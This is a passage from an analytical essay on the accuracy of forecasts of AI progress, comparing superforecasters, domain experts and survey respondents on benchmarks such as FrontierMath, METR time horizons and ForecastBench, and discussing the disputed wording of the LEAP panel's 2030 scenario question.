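The four outcomes weren't independent, because the same advances in language models raised all of these scores. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. If the least likely outcome guaranteed the other three, the chance would be 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. So the results are strong evidence that the superforecasters expected AI progress to be too slow, and weaker evidence that the experts did.

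Participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

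In all six comparisons, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the experts' better results on AI may reflect optimism about their own field as much as knowledge of it.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it didn't beat the rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about quantities that change slowly, which suits such a rule.

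Precise questions remove doubt about what participants were forecasting, but they can still produce framing effects because they must ask for either a year or a probability. Many of the 2022 survey's milestone dates were also too late, and the results of the tournament, which used precise questions, make loose wording a less likely explanation for those errors.

### People who expected fast progress

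A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, tested a very different group. Its 421 respondents, whom it recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter, forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, under the AI Impacts definition, whereas the 2024 survey of researchers put the 50% date at 2042. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

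| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
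| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified and public concern, about right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and too low for OSWorld, Cybench and revenue. This record is much more mixed than the tournament's, as one might expect from forecasters who already believed AI was advancing quickly and had to look only one year ahead.

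Revenue was almost twice the median forecast of $16 billion, partly because the question gave an outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, included an OpenAI number from August 2024, and the true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. If forecasters reasoned by multiplying the starting figure, its being outdated accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold in a year.

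Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate overall as those who expected it later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree on how fast benchmark scores will rise but disagree on how much those scores reveal about progress towards HLMI. In the tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was similarly uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risks. So a good record of forecasting benchmark scores is little help in choosing between HLMI dates of 2030 and 2060.

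### The panel's forecasts for 2026

The median expert on the Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel dates AGI to 2050, if it comes this century. The panel also answers questions about the near future. In November and December 2025, it forecast the best score any AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming contest problems. When researchers released the benchmark in June 2025, leading models solved none of the hard problems without external tools, according to PPC Land's *New benchmark reveals AI coding limitations despite industry claims*.

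The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says the question will resolve at 33% or higher, even if models do worse on later sets of problems. A model had therefore reached the median expert's 2030 forecast before the end of 2026. A quarter of the superforecasters had expected much faster progress, predicting at least 60% by 2030.

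A reader commented on the Institute's post that the set contained only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would get at least five out of 15 right about 5% of the time, and with many models taking the test, one might well do so by luck. The reader added that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 had added only two to the number of problems solved by at least one model.

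The panelists were predicting the best score, and the best of many scores usually includes some luck, so their forecast was too low even if luck raised the result. But the small set makes the result weaker evidence of how far they had underestimated AI's programming ability.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast a measure called the time horizon. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gives models software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. The 80% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. A model with a three-hour horizon may take only a few minutes to do a task that would take a person three hours.

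When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that more than seven months of 2026 were left. A few panelists may have answered after seeing the new figure, which would make the median forecast look better than it was.

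The year isn't over, so this forecast hasn't resolved. The question is about the longest horizon reached, so the answer can't be less than 3 hours and 6 minutes unless METR revises its measurement. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months would mean the horizon doubles about every seven months. At that rate, starting from the Mythos result, it would pass 3.4 hours in early June and reach about 6.6 hours by the end of December. One large jump doesn't establish a rate, but the forecast of 3.4 hours is only 18 minutes above the horizon already measured.

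The panel also forecast when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The experts' date is hard to reconcile with their forecast for 2026, because the two together imply that the horizon would double about every seven months in 2026 and then take two and a half to three years to double again.

The experts may have expected a sharp slowdown, or the difference could be a framing effect, since the 2026 question fixed the date and asked for a horizon, while the other fixed the horizon and asked for a date. Fixing the date produced the faster forecast here but usually produced slower ones in the AI Impacts surveys, although those surveys asked for a probability rather than a length of time. The panel could test the two explanations by asking a random half of its members for the horizon at the end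 of 2030 and the other half for the year when the horizon reaches eight hours.

### The three scenarios for 2030

The panel's most disputed question was about AI progress as a whole. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress up to the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher under favourable conditions. In the rapid scenario, AI can write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days.

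*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the panel (LEAP) asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as best matching the general level of progress. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate. The original report, however, presented the 23% as the chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

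Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that even the slow scenario described a great deal of progress. Panelists had to divide their answers among the three scenarios, with no option for "none of these" or for very little progress. She thought this could anchor them on faster progress than they would otherwise expect. As evidence that the slow scenario was ambitious, she later pointed out that Metaculus users didn't expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

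Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that a future with less progress than the slow scenario would still match that scenario best. He also said that people disagreed about whether the slow scenario set a high bar, since some thought AI had already reached it. More scenarios would have made a long question longer, and other questions in the survey allowed for very little progress. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the Institute, argued that panelists would have put more weight on "slow" if they had found even that scenario too fast.

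Tereick's argument is partly persuasive, because a panelist who expected almost no progress should have answered close to 100% for "slow". But partition dependence would produce roughly the same average answers. Someone with no opinion might give each of the three scenarios 33%, and might give each 25% if a fourth were added for very little progress. Bouchard rightly compared judging the effect of the wording from a single version to judging a drug without a control group. The answers don't show whether the scenarios distorted the forecast.

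Her other objection was that the report had treated the predicted share of panelists choosing "rapid" as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might give that candidate an 80% chance of winning.

The difference can be large, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed with worked examples. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose it anyway. The average share she should expect is

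0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

Her best answer also depends on how the Institute scores it. If the penalty is the square of the error, she should give the average, 36%. If the penalty is the size of the error, she should answer 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. According to titotal, the Institute uses squared errors. Under that rule, her best answer would equal her 23% probability if she expected the whole panel to agree and to be right. The original report's interpretation therefore makes some sense, but only for respondents who knew the scoring rule and expected this of the panel.

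At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, misread the question. He said he thought it asked for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes, and he concluded that it was probably too confusing to be useful. If other participants misread it in different ways, the average mixes answers to several questions, and nobody can now separate them.

The Institute asked about votes because anyone can count the panel's choices, even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. The Institute can therefore score forecasts and reward accurate ones. Ezra Karger, another of the report's authors, argued that the question also separates a stubborn panelist's own views from what the group will say. But when someone answers 50%, readers can't tell whether that person is unsure about AI or about the panel. titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario,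 then adding a separate question about the panel that the Institute could score.

By early December 2025, the Institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The Institute made the same change in *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the panel. Karger maintained that the problem did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which rested on several questions. That seems fair for the report as a whole, but the new wording can't correct answers from people who misunderstood the question.

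The correction also does not test the effect of the missing fourth option. Murphy said the Institute was building framing tests into the panel and would publish more about them. No published test seems to have given random halves of the panel different versions of the scenario question, so the size of any framing effect is unknown.

### The cost of a precise question

Counting votes gave the scenario question an exact resolution rule, but made it harder to understand. Benchmark questions are usually easier to read, but a system can reach the required score without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. RE-Bench, for example, uses tidy research problems with quick feedback, whereas a researcher at an AI company may work with millions of lines of code. A model could beat the human score on RE-Bench and still be unable to do that researcher's job.

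ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI forecasts with that of superforecasters. The panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many of the panel's forecasters who predicted an early date also thought beating the human score wouldn't mean much.

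Many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to information matters more than judgement. The human score comes from 2024, while the AI systems answer newer questions, so the Institute must adjust for differences in difficulty. It also tests several systems every two weeks, which gives one of them a good chance of eventually passing the human score by luck. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in this argument, but the objections are reasonable and came partly from people who were predicting that AI would succeed early.

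The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* has since reported that the best systems are probably about as accurate as the superforecasters. The panel's dates therefore look too late again, though the Institute says the evidence is stronger for a tie than for an AI win. The Institute plans to collect new superforecaster answers in autumn 2026, which would allow a more direct comparison.

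The organisations that run tests also change them. The AI Digest survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the risk from its models' persuasiveness, and the median respondent gave this a 40% chance. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risks, which left the question without an answer. A looser question about whether AI had become dangerously persuasive would not have depended on that list, but people would probably still be arguing about the answer.

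To prepare for such changes, the Institute tied the panel's FrontierMath question to the problems as they stood in April 2025. If Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, alters them, the Institute will commission a test on the originals. If that is impossible, the Institute will decide the answer itself with advice from at least three outside experts. It may also adjust or reject a score if a model has trained on the problems.

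Some of the tournament's questions have resolution rules that depend on someone's judgement. One resolves according to whether Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Anyone will be able to check what Bostrom has said, but he will have to decide what counts as AGI.
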